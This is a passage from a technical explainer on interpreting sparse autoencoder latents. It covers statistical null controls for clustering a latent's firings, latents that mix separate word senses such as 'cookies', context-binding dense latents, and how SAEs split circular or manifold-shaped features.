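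Shuffled groups of equal size control for the effect of cluster size on scores computed after clustering. The average of 20 inputs is noisier than the average of 180, so it can look distinctive by chance. To control for this, the researcher keeps the cluster sizes but assigns inputs to them at random. Shuffling is far too weak a test of the clustering itself. Splitting 500 points from a single bell curve into random halves removes about 0.2% of the variance, while cutting them at the mean removes 64%. For a harder comparison, the researcher can pick k inputs at random as centres and assign every other input to the nearest one. *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters* (Akhanli and Hennig, 2020) similarly uses random clusterings of the same data to put different measures of cluster quality on a common scale.

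### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, built a null model into the choice of k. Their gap statistic compares the fall in W_k with the fall in data that have no clusters. As Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, set it out, the procedure is:

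1. Cluster the data for each k from 1 up to some maximum and record log W_k.
2. Draw B reference data sets of the same size, with points spread uniformly over a box that encloses the data.
3. Cluster each reference set in the same way and record log W*_k.
4. Subtract the real value from the average reference value:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \log W^{*}_{kb} - \log W_k$$

5. Choose the smallest k for which

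$$\text{Gap}(k) \ge \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$$

where s_k is the standard deviation of the reference values log W*_k, multiplied by √(1 + 1/B) to allow for simulation error.

Unlike many rules for choosing k, this one can return k = 1. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 removes 75% of the variance in uniform reference data, which lowers log W by 1.39. For the single bell curve, log W falls by only 1.01, so the gap shrinks by about 0.37 and the rule stops at one cluster. For the two bell curves four standard deviations apart, log W falls by 1.68, so the gap grows by 0.29 and the rule moves on to k = 2. If the centres are only three standard deviations apart, the split removes just under 75% of the variance, and the rule returns one cluster even though the data have two peaks.

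Software defaults can change the estimated number of clusters. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes the R function clusGap. By default, clusGap sums plain distances, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues used squared distances, and it applies a slightly different stopping rule. Setting d.power = 2 and choosing the method "Tibs2001SEmax" restores the original procedure. The manual also recommends about 500 reference sets for a stable result, although the default is 100.

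The gap statistic has some known weaknesses that matter for latents. Mohajer and colleagues cite earlier reports that it overestimates the number of clusters and that it can fail on exponentially distributed data, which is roughly the shape of a bell curve's far tail. They simulated two round clusters in two dimensions with centres five standard deviations apart, and the statistic found both only while the larger cluster had less than about six times as many points as the smaller. In another simulation, with 100 dimensions, the gap kept rising with k, so the rule never produced an answer. It is therefore safer to project activations onto a few dozen axes first, and to compute those axes from separate documents so that they aren't fitted to the data being tested.

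### SigClust

*Statistical Significance of Clustering for High-Dimension, Low–Sample Size Data* (Liu, Hayes and colleagues, 2008) introduced SigClust, which tests a single two-way split. Its null hypothesis is that all the data come from one Gaussian. The test statistic is the cluster index W₂/W₁, the share of variance left after 2-means clustering, so a low value means a strong split.

SigClust first computes this index for the real data and estimates the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal axes. It then simulates many data sets of the same size from a Gaussian with those variances, runs 2-means on each, and records their indices. The Gaussian's mean and orientation don't matter, because shifting or rotating data doesn't change the index. The p-value is the share of simulated indices at least as low as the real one.

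Estimating the variances is the hard part when there are thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred firings. Huang and colleagues show that the largest variances then come out too high. By their formula, an inflated λ₁ makes the simulated splits look stronger, so the test becomes too cautious. The original version of SigClust also raised all small variances to an estimated noise level, which can instead produce many false positives when one axis dominates. Their remedy subtracts a constant from the large variances to keep the total correct. This remedy has its own failures when no axis stands out much, so they recommend combining it with the original version. Projecting onto a few dozen axes avoids most of this difficulty.

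A low p-value from SigClust makes a single Gaussian implausible, but it doesn't establish that there are two groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform data may not count as one cluster under their definition. Splitting the evenly spread interval in two removes 75% of its variance, compared with 64% for a Gaussian, so the test can treat it as more clustered than a Gaussian. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) likewise warns that SigClust is unsuited to non-normal data and proposes a null with a single peak of any shape. If SigClust rejects the Gaussian while the gap statistic returns k = 1, the latent may have a continuous band of inputs or two overlapping groups.

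Rare meanings are difficult for SigClust too. If a share q of the inputs has its centre a distance d from the centre of the rest, splitting it off reduces the variance by q(1−q)d². This is 0.25d² at q = 0.5 but only about a fifth as much at q = 0.05. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) gives an example in which standard SigClust cannot confirm a split between a few outliers and the remaining points. If browser cookies made up only 5% of latent 52496's firings, a negative result would be weak evidence against a separate cookie cluster, and collecting more web pages would be a better next step than running more simulations.

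For structure at several levels, Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, tests every k separately. The statistic compares how much the kth cluster helped with how much the next one helps:

$$\delta_k = \frac{W_{k-1} - W_k}{W_k - W_{k+1}} - 1$$

The p-value for each k is the share of uniform reference sets whose δ_k is at least as large as the observed one. Testing each k separately could reveal a split between food and browser data at k = 2 and a further split between login and tracking cookies at k = 3, whereas a rule that returns a single k would give only one of these values.

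At a 5% significance level, testing a dictionary of 65,536 latents would yield nearly 3,300 false positives even if none had any structure. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pérez-Reche uses across values of k, limits the expected share of false discoveries and can also be applied across latents. But it needs very small p-values, and 1,000 simulations can't distinguish a p-value of one in a thousand from one in a million. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) addresses this by fitting a Gaussian to the simulated indices and reading the p-value from its tail, which is reasonable as long as the indices are close to Gaussian that far into the tail.

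### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

An ordinary test of whether the clusters' averages differ is badly misleading here, because it assumes that the groups were chosen without looking at the values. For example, cutting 200 points from a single bell curve at the mean puts all the high values in one group. The two halves then have averages about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and a t-test gives a statistic of around 19, where 2 is normally enough for significance.

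Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 data sets, each with 100 points of pure noise in two dimensions. They grouped each set into three clusters and tested a random pair of clusters for a difference in means. The p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they were far too small. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, found the same for k-means. Testing clusters on the same data used to find them is a common mistake in genetics, where researchers cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters.

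Splitting the sample does not fix the problem. Gao and colleagues clustered half of the noise, assigned each point in the other half to a cluster by its three nearest neighbours, and ran the test on the second half only, but the p-values were still far too small. In the bell curve example, suppose the first half of the data puts the boundary at zero. New points above zero go into one group and new points below zero into the other, so the groups' averages again differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. This happens because the second half's values still determine which group each point joins, even though they had no influence on the boundary.

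Their solution is to compare the observed difference only with data sets that would have produced the same clusters. With the rest of the data held fixed, imagine pushing two clusters together or pulling them apart along the line between their averages. At some distances the algorithm would still return those clusters, and at others it wouldn't. In one of their examples the averages are 4 units apart, and the clusters survive at any distance of 2.8 or more. If φ is the distance that noise alone would produce, the corrected p-value is

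$$p = \frac{P(\varphi \ge 4)}{P(\varphi \ge 2.8)}$$

The ordinary test uses only the numerator. Dividing by the chance of getting these clusters makes the p-value larger. Gao and colleagues prove that this corrected p-value gives the correct rate of false positives under their model. Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means by also requiring every intermediate step of the algorithm to come out the same.

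The guarantee assumes that observations are independent and that the noise is Gaussian, uncorrelated between dimensions, and has the same known variance in each. Activations satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. Keeping one firing per document helps with independence, and rescaling the axes helps with the rest, but the p-value is then only approximate. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts the approach to one measurement at a time. This is similar to the natural follow-up for latent 52496, which is to test whether, say, a latent for ovens is more active in one cluster. The test's Gaussian assumption fits poorly there, because a sparse latent is exactly zero on most tokens.

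For most latents, simulated nulls are more practical. The gap statistic and SigClust avoid this error because they cluster each null data set afresh, so the null results come from the same search as the real ones. Held-out data are also useful if the researcher clusters the second half independently and compares the two groupings, which is the idea behind prediction strength.

### Null controls in a study of latent groups

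*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) shows how much null controls can change how a result is interpreted. Levinson studied groups of latents rather than the structure inside a single latent, looking for groups in Gemma 2 9B whose joint activity fills a triangle or a shape with more corners. Each corner would stand for one possibility, such as first-, second- or third-person text, and a point inside the shape for a mixture of them.

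Levinson started with the 16,384 latents of a layer-20 SAE, grouped those with similar decoder directions, fitted a shape to each group's contribution to the residual stream, and kept 13 candidates. To form null groups, Levinson divided the latents at random into sets with the same distribution of sizes. Only three of these null groups passed the same screening.

In the main test, a linear model predicted the log-probabilities of 50 possible next tokens from a point's position in the shape. Levinson compared its accuracy with that of the best single latent in the group. If each latent only covers its own region, position should add nothing. Position predicted better than the best latent in five of the 13 real groups: near the corners in three and in the interior in four. It did not do better in any null group, in either place. According to a table caption, one null group passed the interior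 test, but this appears to be a mistake, since the table gives p = 1.00 for all three null groups and the main text reports that none passed.

Five of the 13 real groups passed and none of the three null groups did, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. If real and null groups were equally likely to pass, and five of the 16 passed, all three null groups would fail about 29% of the time. The null groups were also larger, with 17, 47 and 51 latents against 4 to 26 in the real ones. The position model had to beat the best latent for each token, which is harder in a larger group. The screening result is arguably more persuasive. If a random group were as likely to pass screening as a real one, a split of 13 to 3 or better would occur only about 1% of the time. This calculation treats the groups as independent, but some may share latents because Levinson ran the clustering at two resolutions.

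The other tests did not clearly separate the real groups from the null groups. In one, Levinson steered the model by adding a vector to its activations to push its text towards a chosen corner, and a second model judged whether the continuation matched that corner's description. All eight real groups that qualified for this test had positive scores, from 0.118 to 0.419. But the null groups scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358, and the best of them beat seven of the eight real groups. Levinson therefore treats steering as evidence only for the top-scoring group, which had also passed the prediction test near its corners. Another test checked whether different corners lead to different next-token predictions, and the result was positive for all 13 real groups and all three null groups.

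Generating null data for a single latent takes far less work than generating a null group that needs its own fitted shape, so there is little reason to stop at three. For latent 52496, a researcher could generate 1,000 artificial sets of firings. Each should have the same number of firings and distribution of strengths as the real set, because a difference in size could distort the comparison, as it may have done here.

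## Separate meanings under one latent

When a latent's firings show more structure than a suitable null model produces, the next step is to identify the kind of structure. The easiest kind to describe is a set of separate meanings, like the food and browser senses of latent 52496.

### Word senses and word forms

The idea that one vector can contain several meanings is older than SAEs. Earlier language software gave each word a single fixed vector, so "tie" had the same vector in text about clothing and text about football. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) showed that such a vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the word's senses:

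$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{drawn match}} + \dots$$

Sparse coding, a forerunner of the SAE, could approximately recover the senses from this sum.

A transformer computes a new activation for each occurrence of a word, and each occurrence normally has only one sense. If a latent fires on two senses of the same word, it may combine the two meanings or represent only the word form.

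*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measured how much word form matters for neurons in nine models, using two kinds of sentence pairs. Some pairs shared a word but not its meaning, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside. Others shared a meaning but used different words. In every model, neuron activity was more similar for the pairs that shared a word, though this difference shrank with depth. In GPT-2, it fell from 74% in the first layer to 29% in the last, as a share of the similarity gap between unrelated pairs and pairs that shared both word and meaning.

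The study used a simpler test for SAE latents, counting a latent as sense-blind if it fired on both senses of a word and its average activations for the two were less than half a standard deviation apart. This test is rough because there were only about ten sentences per sense. A latent whose true averages differ by exactly half a standard deviation would count as sense-blind about half the time.

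Firing equally strongly on two senses of a word also doesn't show what a latent represents. Latent 5132 of a GPT-2 SAE fires about equally on both senses of 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", and it is the study's main example for its conclusion that sense-blind latents encode word form. But this latent fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly represent the form of any particular word.

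A better test varies the word and the meaning separately. If latent 52496 represents the word form, it should fire on "a smart cookie", meaning a clever person, but not on "biscuits". If it combines two meanings, it should fire on "biscuits" and perhaps on "tracking pixels", but not on "a smart cookie".

### What larger dictionaries separate

A larger dictionary might give each meaning its own latent. In an early example from 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. In the smallest, which had 512 latents, one latent fired on nearly all text in base64, a way of writing computer data with only letters, digits and two other symbols. In the dictionary with 4,096 latents, three latents fired on base64 text. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the examples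 that activated it most strongly and found that they encoded ordinary text.

The latents for letters and digits also had different effects. Both raised the scores of typical base64 tokens, but the digit latent gave much lower scores to further digits. This is because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a second digit token never follows a single-digit one.

The original latent covered inputs with different triggers and different likely continuations, but "base64" correctly labeled them all. Latent 52496 is a harder case because food and browser data share little except the word.

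*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested word senses with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For each pair, the test was whether the same latent was the most active one on the word in both sentences. In GPT-2 small, accuracy rose with dictionary size but levelled off at about 49,000 latents. Separation of different meanings improved from around the sixth layer.

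They also checked which next tokens these latents promoted. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the list included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, it included "Layout" and "occupied". The result for "ball" in the sense of a dance was less convincing. The top tokens included "oons" and "istics", which turn "ball" into "balloons" and "ballistics", so the latent was probably responding to the letters.

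*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found less benefit from a larger dictionary. Increasing the number of latents in GPT-2 from 32,000 to 128,000 raised the sense-blind share from 24.1% to 25.7% in layer 5 and from 17.7% to 22.4% in layer 8. The two findings are compatible because Minegishi and colleagues looked only at the most active latent. A larger dictionary can make a food latent the most active one for "cookies" in a recipe while other latents still respond to the word in any sense.

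### Training against blended latents

Levinson's MetaSAEs method, which produced the separate cookie latents, changes the training instead of the dictionary size. A small second SAE, the meta SAE, treats the main SAE's decoder directions as data and learns to rebuild each one from a few parts. For GPT-2 large, the main SAE had 20,480 latents and the meta SAE had 1,800. That is too few to memorise every direction, so the meta SAE has to find parts that many directions share. Each main latent then incurs a penalty that is high when the meta SAE rebuilds its direction well:

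$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here d̂_i is the reconstruction of decoder direction d_i, and σ² controls how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. With σ² = 1, squared errors of 0.1 and 0.5 give penalties of 0.90 and 0.61. The main SAE's loss includes the average penalty multiplied by a weight λ.

Training alternates between the two networks. The main SAE trains for ten steps while the meta SAE stays fixed, which pushes each direction away from its current reconstruction. The meta SAE then trains for five steps on the new directions.

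The penalty depends only on decoder directions, not on the inputs. If the direction of latent 52496 were close to the sum of food and web-privacy directions that many other latents also used, the meta SAE would rebuild it easily, so the penalty would favour separate latents. But if the direction stood for the word form "cookies" and shared little with other directions, the penalty would be low even though the latent fires on both senses. The penalty can also be high for a reasonable combination, such as the Einstein latent.

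Levinson found that reconstruction error on GPT-2 large rose by 9.3% at the best setting (λ = 0.3, σ² = 1). Running the model on SAE reconstructions raised its next-token loss by 2.5% with an ordinary SAE and 3.1% with the new one. Raising λ to 1 increased reconstruction error by 13 to 20% and made latents fire together more, the opposite of the intended effect.

In return, the average absolute correlation between the firings of two latents fell by 7.5%, and the average fuzzing score for labels rose from 0.230 to 0.248. Both gains are modest. Only 51.6% of the new latents scored higher on fuzzing than the old latents matched to them. The 7.5% drop, from 0.00227 to 0.00210, is relative to a single ordinary SAE. Four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215. If Levinson measured them in the same way, the new SAE's correlation is only about 2% lower than theirs.

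Levinson searched for old latents whose firings correlated with those of several new latents. The table gives four examples, the first two from GPT-2 large and the others from Gemma 2 9B. The last column is φ, the correlation between the new latent's firings and the old one's.

| Word | Old latent's fuzzing score | Meaning of new latent | New latent's fuzzing score | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too | 0.727 | excess | 0.681 | 0.710 |
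| | | "also" | 0.174 | 0.799 |
| let | 0.641 | suggestion or invitation | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| | | change of topic | 0.273 | 0.486 |
| | | permission | 0.497 | 0.435 |
| cookies | 0.493 | food | 0.548 | 0.741 |
| | | web privacy and browser storage | 0.345 | 0.875 |
| | | user tracking | 0.541 | 0.621 |
| flash | 0.602 | sudden event | 0.363 | 0.857 |
| | | Adobe Flash software | 0.725 | 0.173 |

Separating meanings doesn't necessarily produce labels that predict firings better. Six of the ten new latents scored lower than the latent they came from, and for every word the new latents' average score was below the original latent's. Adobe Flash is the clearest success, because the new latent isolates a rare meaning and has the highest score in the Gemma half of the table.

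The φ values also show how cleanly the firings separate. Suppose the old latent fires N times and a new one fires on a share q of those tokens and nowhere else. If both are rare, then

$$\varphi \approx \frac{qN}{\sqrt{N \cdot qN}} = \sqrt{q}$$

so φ² is roughly the share that the new latent covers. For new latents that never fire together, the φ² values can add up to at most about 1. The totals for "let" and "flash" are 0.90 and 0.76, which is consistent with a clean division. But the food latent and the first web latent for "cookies" add up to 0.55 + 0.77 = 1.32, so they must often fire on the same tokens. By the rules of correlation, their φ with each other has to be at least 0.32. This fits the web latent's description, which includes the phrase "weaker for food mentions". The new dictionary therefore reduced the mixing for "cookies" without ending it. The two latents for "too" also overlap,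 with a total of 1.14.

### Hidden mixing in heavily used latents

Levinson selected these cases because they looked mixed, so they don't indicate how common mixing is. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 of their latents, and paid particular attention to the latents that account for most of the activation. Their measure of a latent's importance on input x is its dominance:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

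An ordinary dictionary-wide score gives every latent equal weight, which can hide problems in a few heavily used ones. The latents were therefore sorted into quarters by their share of all SAE activation on an input, averaged over inputs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently firing latents supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input.

Their score, called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), is the ranking test described earlier, in which a judge model uses only the label to order a weak, a medium and a strong example. Dominance determines which latents are compared with each other but doesn't affect a latent's own score. To check the ranking test, Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a label that swapped the strong and medium triggers. The correct label scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features. On methods that test only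 whether a feature fires, it scored higher for at most 22, because both labels name the same triggers.

The most dominant quarter of latents scored slightly lower on average, but the gap varied a lot between SAEs. That quarter scored lower than the rest in 65.2% of SAEs. The gap was largest for BatchTopK (5.9 percentage points) and TopK (5.1), while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. Among larger models, the dominant quarter did worse in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B but in only 42 to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models, which is no more than chance would give. The most important latents therefore tend to be the least interpretable only in some kinds of SAE.

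A low ranking score also doesn't prove that a latent has separate meanings. The concept may be hard to put into words, or the firing strength may depend on something the label omits. And a latent with two meanings can score well if its label names both.

Zhang and Wang addressed the question more directly with experiments on artificial data, where the true concepts are known. They compared the latents of 105 SAEs with single concepts, pairs joined by "and", and pairs joined by "or". A latent for Einstein as both scientist and German would match an "and" pair, while a latent for baked or browser cookies would match an "or" pair. On held-out data, dominant latents had an average correlation of 0.45 with the best single concept, 0.14 with the best "and" pair and 0.62 with the best "or" pair. For other latents, the averages were 0.27, 0.07 and 0.36. Latents that mixed alternatives were thus common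 throughout these dictionaries, and "or" pairs had a larger advantage over single concepts among dominant latents.

### Context-binding latents

Some frequently active latents seem to change meaning from one document to the next. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents of Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Many form pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers the two ends of one line. In the middle layers, some pairs fire on long stretches of text and switch from one latent to the other when the topic changes. In one article, latent 7541 in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, and its partner, latent 2009, fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference.

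The labels a language model produced for latent 7541 depended heavily on whether the five examples it saw came from the same document. It produced labels such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music" when they did, and labels such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" when each example came from a different document.

To test whether these directions influence the model, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma the beginning of a document and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had fired. They generated one continuation normally and one steered towards each latent. A judge model decided which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or answered "unclear". In two of the pairs, 76.5% and 81.5% of the judgements that steering changed moved in the intended direction. Across the 11 best pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in 2 to 5% of cases when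 the phrases came from the same document, but in 53 to 80% when they came from other documents.

Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction might work like a register that stores the current topic, but they acknowledge that it could instead have a constant, very abstract meaning. Suppose one latent stood for background information and the other for news. Steering in the casino article would then produce casino facts or news of the sale, and phrases from an article on healthcare would give the judge little help. Running the same test on a pair with a known, constant meaning would show how much of the rise in "unclear" answers comes from changing the document.

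If the register reading is right, no fixed list of senses can describe the latent. Clustering its firings would mostly group them by the topics of particular documents, so adding documents would add clusters, few of which would reappear in held-out text. Sampling only one or two firings per document is sensible for most latents, but here it would hide the pattern within each document. A researcher who suspects context binding could instead take ten documents with fifty firings each and label the latent separately for each one. If the labels are specific but unrelated, a rule such as "the topic currently under discussion" describes the latent better than a list.

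### Recognising separate meanings

If a latent has separate meanings, there should be a gap between groups of its firings. One can use the exploration documents to find the axis that best separates the proposed groups, and then plot held-out firings along it. The axis has to come from other documents because, with more dimensions than firings, some axis will nearly always separate any two groups. For two equally common bell curves of the same width, the density halfway between the centres is about 27% of the peak if the centres are four standard deviations apart and 64% if they are three apart, and there is no dip if they are two or less apart.

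The groups should also have different triggers. *DUNE* (2026) relies on this when it separates a neuron's concepts by their upstream causes, as Dreyer and colleagues did. But different triggers aren't enough. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in Pythia-160M, one for "they" and one for "he" and "she", that never fired together in a fresh sample but had similar decoder directions. If one latent covered all three words, its triggers would be easy to tell apart, but "third-person pronoun" would still be a good label for all three.

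Finally, there should be few intermediate cases. The best way to check is to read the firings between the groups with as much context as possible. A firing counts against separate meanings if a reader with the full context still can't choose between the labels, or if both labels fit equally well. Ambiguous page openings like "Cookies" don't count, and neither does a bakery's privacy notice that mentions both kinds of cookie, since each mention still has one meaning. If none of 100 randomly chosen firings counts against separate meanings, the true share of such firings is probably below 3%.

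By this standard, "flash" is a more convincing example than "let", because hardly any uses fall between a burst of light and a piece of software. But "Let me show you" is an invitation phrased as a request for permission, and "Let me now turn to" uses almost the same words to change the topic. The three uses of "let" may therefore form a continuum, even though Levinson's dictionary has a latent for each.

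## Continuous variation inside a latent

The three uses of "let" have no sharp boundaries between them, and some latents cover a range with no natural divisions. A latent might fire on times from early morning to noon, or on colours from orange to yellow. Its firings then lie along a manifold, and the number of sub-concepts depends on how finely someone divides it.

Clustering can't determine how many concepts a latent holds when its firings spread evenly along a line. K-means cuts the line into k equal pieces and leaves 1/k² of the variance. Two clusters remove 75%, three remove 89% and four remove 94%, so each extra cluster helps less than the one before and no value of k stands out. The boundaries also shift from sample to sample, especially when the firings lie on a circle. For continuous variation like this, one label for the whole range plus a number for the position along it describes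 the firings better than a list of sub-labels.

### Two tests for a shape that needs two dimensions

In the best-known example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the activations rebuilt from one group had the days of the week in order around a circle. Two other groups showed the same pattern for months and for the years of the 20th century.

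A two-dimensional plot may show two one-dimensional features rather than one two-dimensional feature. The two might be independent, like latitude and longitude, or they might never occur together, like two dog breeds that each have their own direction. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes turns it into either case. Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers use two indices to measure how close the data come.

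Let f be the point in the plane that represents an input, and let a and b be its coordinates after a rotation. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad I(a;b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits one coordinate provides about the other. If S is near zero, some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The procedure tries 1,000 angles and estimates the probabilities by counting points in a 40 × 40 grid.

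The ε-mixture index looks for a narrow straight band that contains as many points as possible:

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big( |v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]} \Big)$$

The vector v sets the band's orientation and c sets its position. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. A high M suggests that one feature is often off. If half the points lay on a baking axis and half on a browser axis, a band along either axis would contain half of them, so M would be at least 0.5.

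Suppose the seven weekdays are equally common and sit exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon. The best band passes through two corners, so M is 2/7, or 0.29. The rotation with the least mutual information puts six of the corners into three pairs, with each pair sharing a coordinate on one axis. That coordinate still narrows the day down to one or two, which gives S = 1.95 bits out of the 2.81 needed to identify a day. A round Gaussian cloud would have a lower M, about 0.08, but its S would be zero. A two-dimensional feature should have both a high S and a low M.

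Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by S × (1 − M). The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining S and M differently kept the weekdays and years near the top but moved the months down to 105th. The indices are therefore better for finding candidates than for deciding individual cases.

Neither index tests for continuity. A heptagon with seven tight clusters and nothing between them gets a high S, and the weekdays form separate clusters in ordinary text. To test whether Mistral 7B could represent points between these clusters, Engels and colleagues gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday, so the gaps seem to come from how people write about days. Seven labels may still suit a latent that fires on ordinary mentions of days.

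Engels and colleagues computed both indices for groups of latents. One could also compute them for the firings of a single latent, in a plane fitted on other documents. But a low separability index wouldn't rule out a circle, because the latent might cover only a short arc, which is almost straight. On a circle of radius one, the ends of a 60° arc are 1 apart, and the arc's midpoint is only 0.13 from the straight line between them.

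### How many latents a circle needs

An SAE can end up with dozens of latents for one circle. If it can use only one latent for each point on a circle of radius one, it can reconstruct that point only as a multiple of the latent's decoder direction. When the point and the direction are an angle δ apart, the closest multiple misses by sin δ.

With n directions spaced evenly around the circle, the worst-placed point is halfway between two of them, at an angle of π/n from each. Keeping its error to 0.1 requires

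$$\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right) \le 0.1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\pi}{\arcsin 0.1} \approx 31.4$$

so the SAE needs 32 latents. If the circle represents the week, each latent covers about five and a quarter hours. An error of 0.2 would need only 16 latents, and an error of 0.05 would need 63. The number of "concepts" thus follows from the required accuracy, and turning all the directions by the same angle would work just as well.

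If two latents can fire at once, however, three directions 120° apart reconstruct every point exactly, because each point lies between two neighbouring directions and is a positive combination of them.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Consider a feature that occupies d dimensions, with activations of length t, and an SAE that uses at most k latents for each input. If k is less than d, the number N of decoder directions needed for an error of at most ε satisfies

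$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where C depends on d, k and how much of the space the feature covers. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, the exponent is 5, and halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. With three active latents it is 1 again, and with six active latents, six directions are enough.

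The theorem counts each direction as a line extending both ways, which would reduce the circle's count from 32 to 16, but an SAE latent can't go below zero, so it covers only one side. The theorem also assumes that the feature fills a whole patch of its d-dimensional space. A single curve that winds through six dimensions doesn't, and with one active latent the number of directions required grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The larger exponents therefore have little bearing on ordinary one-dimensional ranges such as age or temperature.

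Some training methods favour extra latents even when a few would be enough. Suppose an SAE has two perpendicular directions and is trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of its activations. Reconstructing a point of length one halfway between them requires activations of about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. A third latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such an in-between direction lowers the loss if the penalty isn't too large and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Their proof doesn't cover Top-K SAEs, which have no such penalty.

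### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the usual picture of activations as sums of directions. In their additive mixture of manifolds, every active concept contributes a point from its own manifold:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here x is the activation, S is the small set of active concepts, m_i is a position on manifold i, and f_i maps that position into activation space. The activation for a text about a hot Tuesday might combine a point on a temperature curve with a point on the weekday circle. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the usual weighted sum of directions.

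An SAE captures a manifold if one small group of latents rebuilds all of it:

$$\Big\lVert x_m - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x_m)\, D_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x_m \text{ on the manifold}$$

S* is the fixed group, z_i is the activation of latent i, and D_i is its decoder direction. The group may have no more latents than the dimensions the manifold occupies, which is two for a circle. The latents' activations then work like coordinates. Because activations can't be negative, two latents can cover a full circle only with the SAE's bias. In a toy experiment by Engels and colleagues, an SAE with two latents used its bias this way.

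In tiling, different latents fire on different stretches of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, these stretches overlap little, as in the circle with 32 directions. In dilution, several redundant latents fire on every stretch, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

They tested these ideas on artificial data with known manifolds. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres and helices, made six versions of each, and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They then trained Top-K SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents per point. To measure how well an SAE captured a shape, they chose as many latents as the shape has dimensions and calculated how much of its variance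 those latents could reconstruct.

Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, redundant latents fired on every point. That number is surprisingly low, because the four shapes in each data point occupy about 2.6 dimensions each on average and so need roughly ten latents between them. Even the best setting therefore can't fully capture all four shapes at once.

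Bhalla and colleagues studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B using SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They filled templates such as "They are {age} years old" with different values for ages, days, years, colours, temperatures and other concepts. As they added latents, the share of variance reconstructed kept rising even when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. They conclude that these SAEs dilute manifolds instead of capturing them. This result is an average over manifolds and SAE designs, so individual concepts may do better or worse.

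Different SAEs also divided the shapes in different places, and their latents aligned poorly when compared by decoder direction. On inputs from a single manifold, however, the latents' activations represented the shape in closely matching ways. The shape is therefore more stable across SAEs than the way any one SAE divides it.

### What one latent sees

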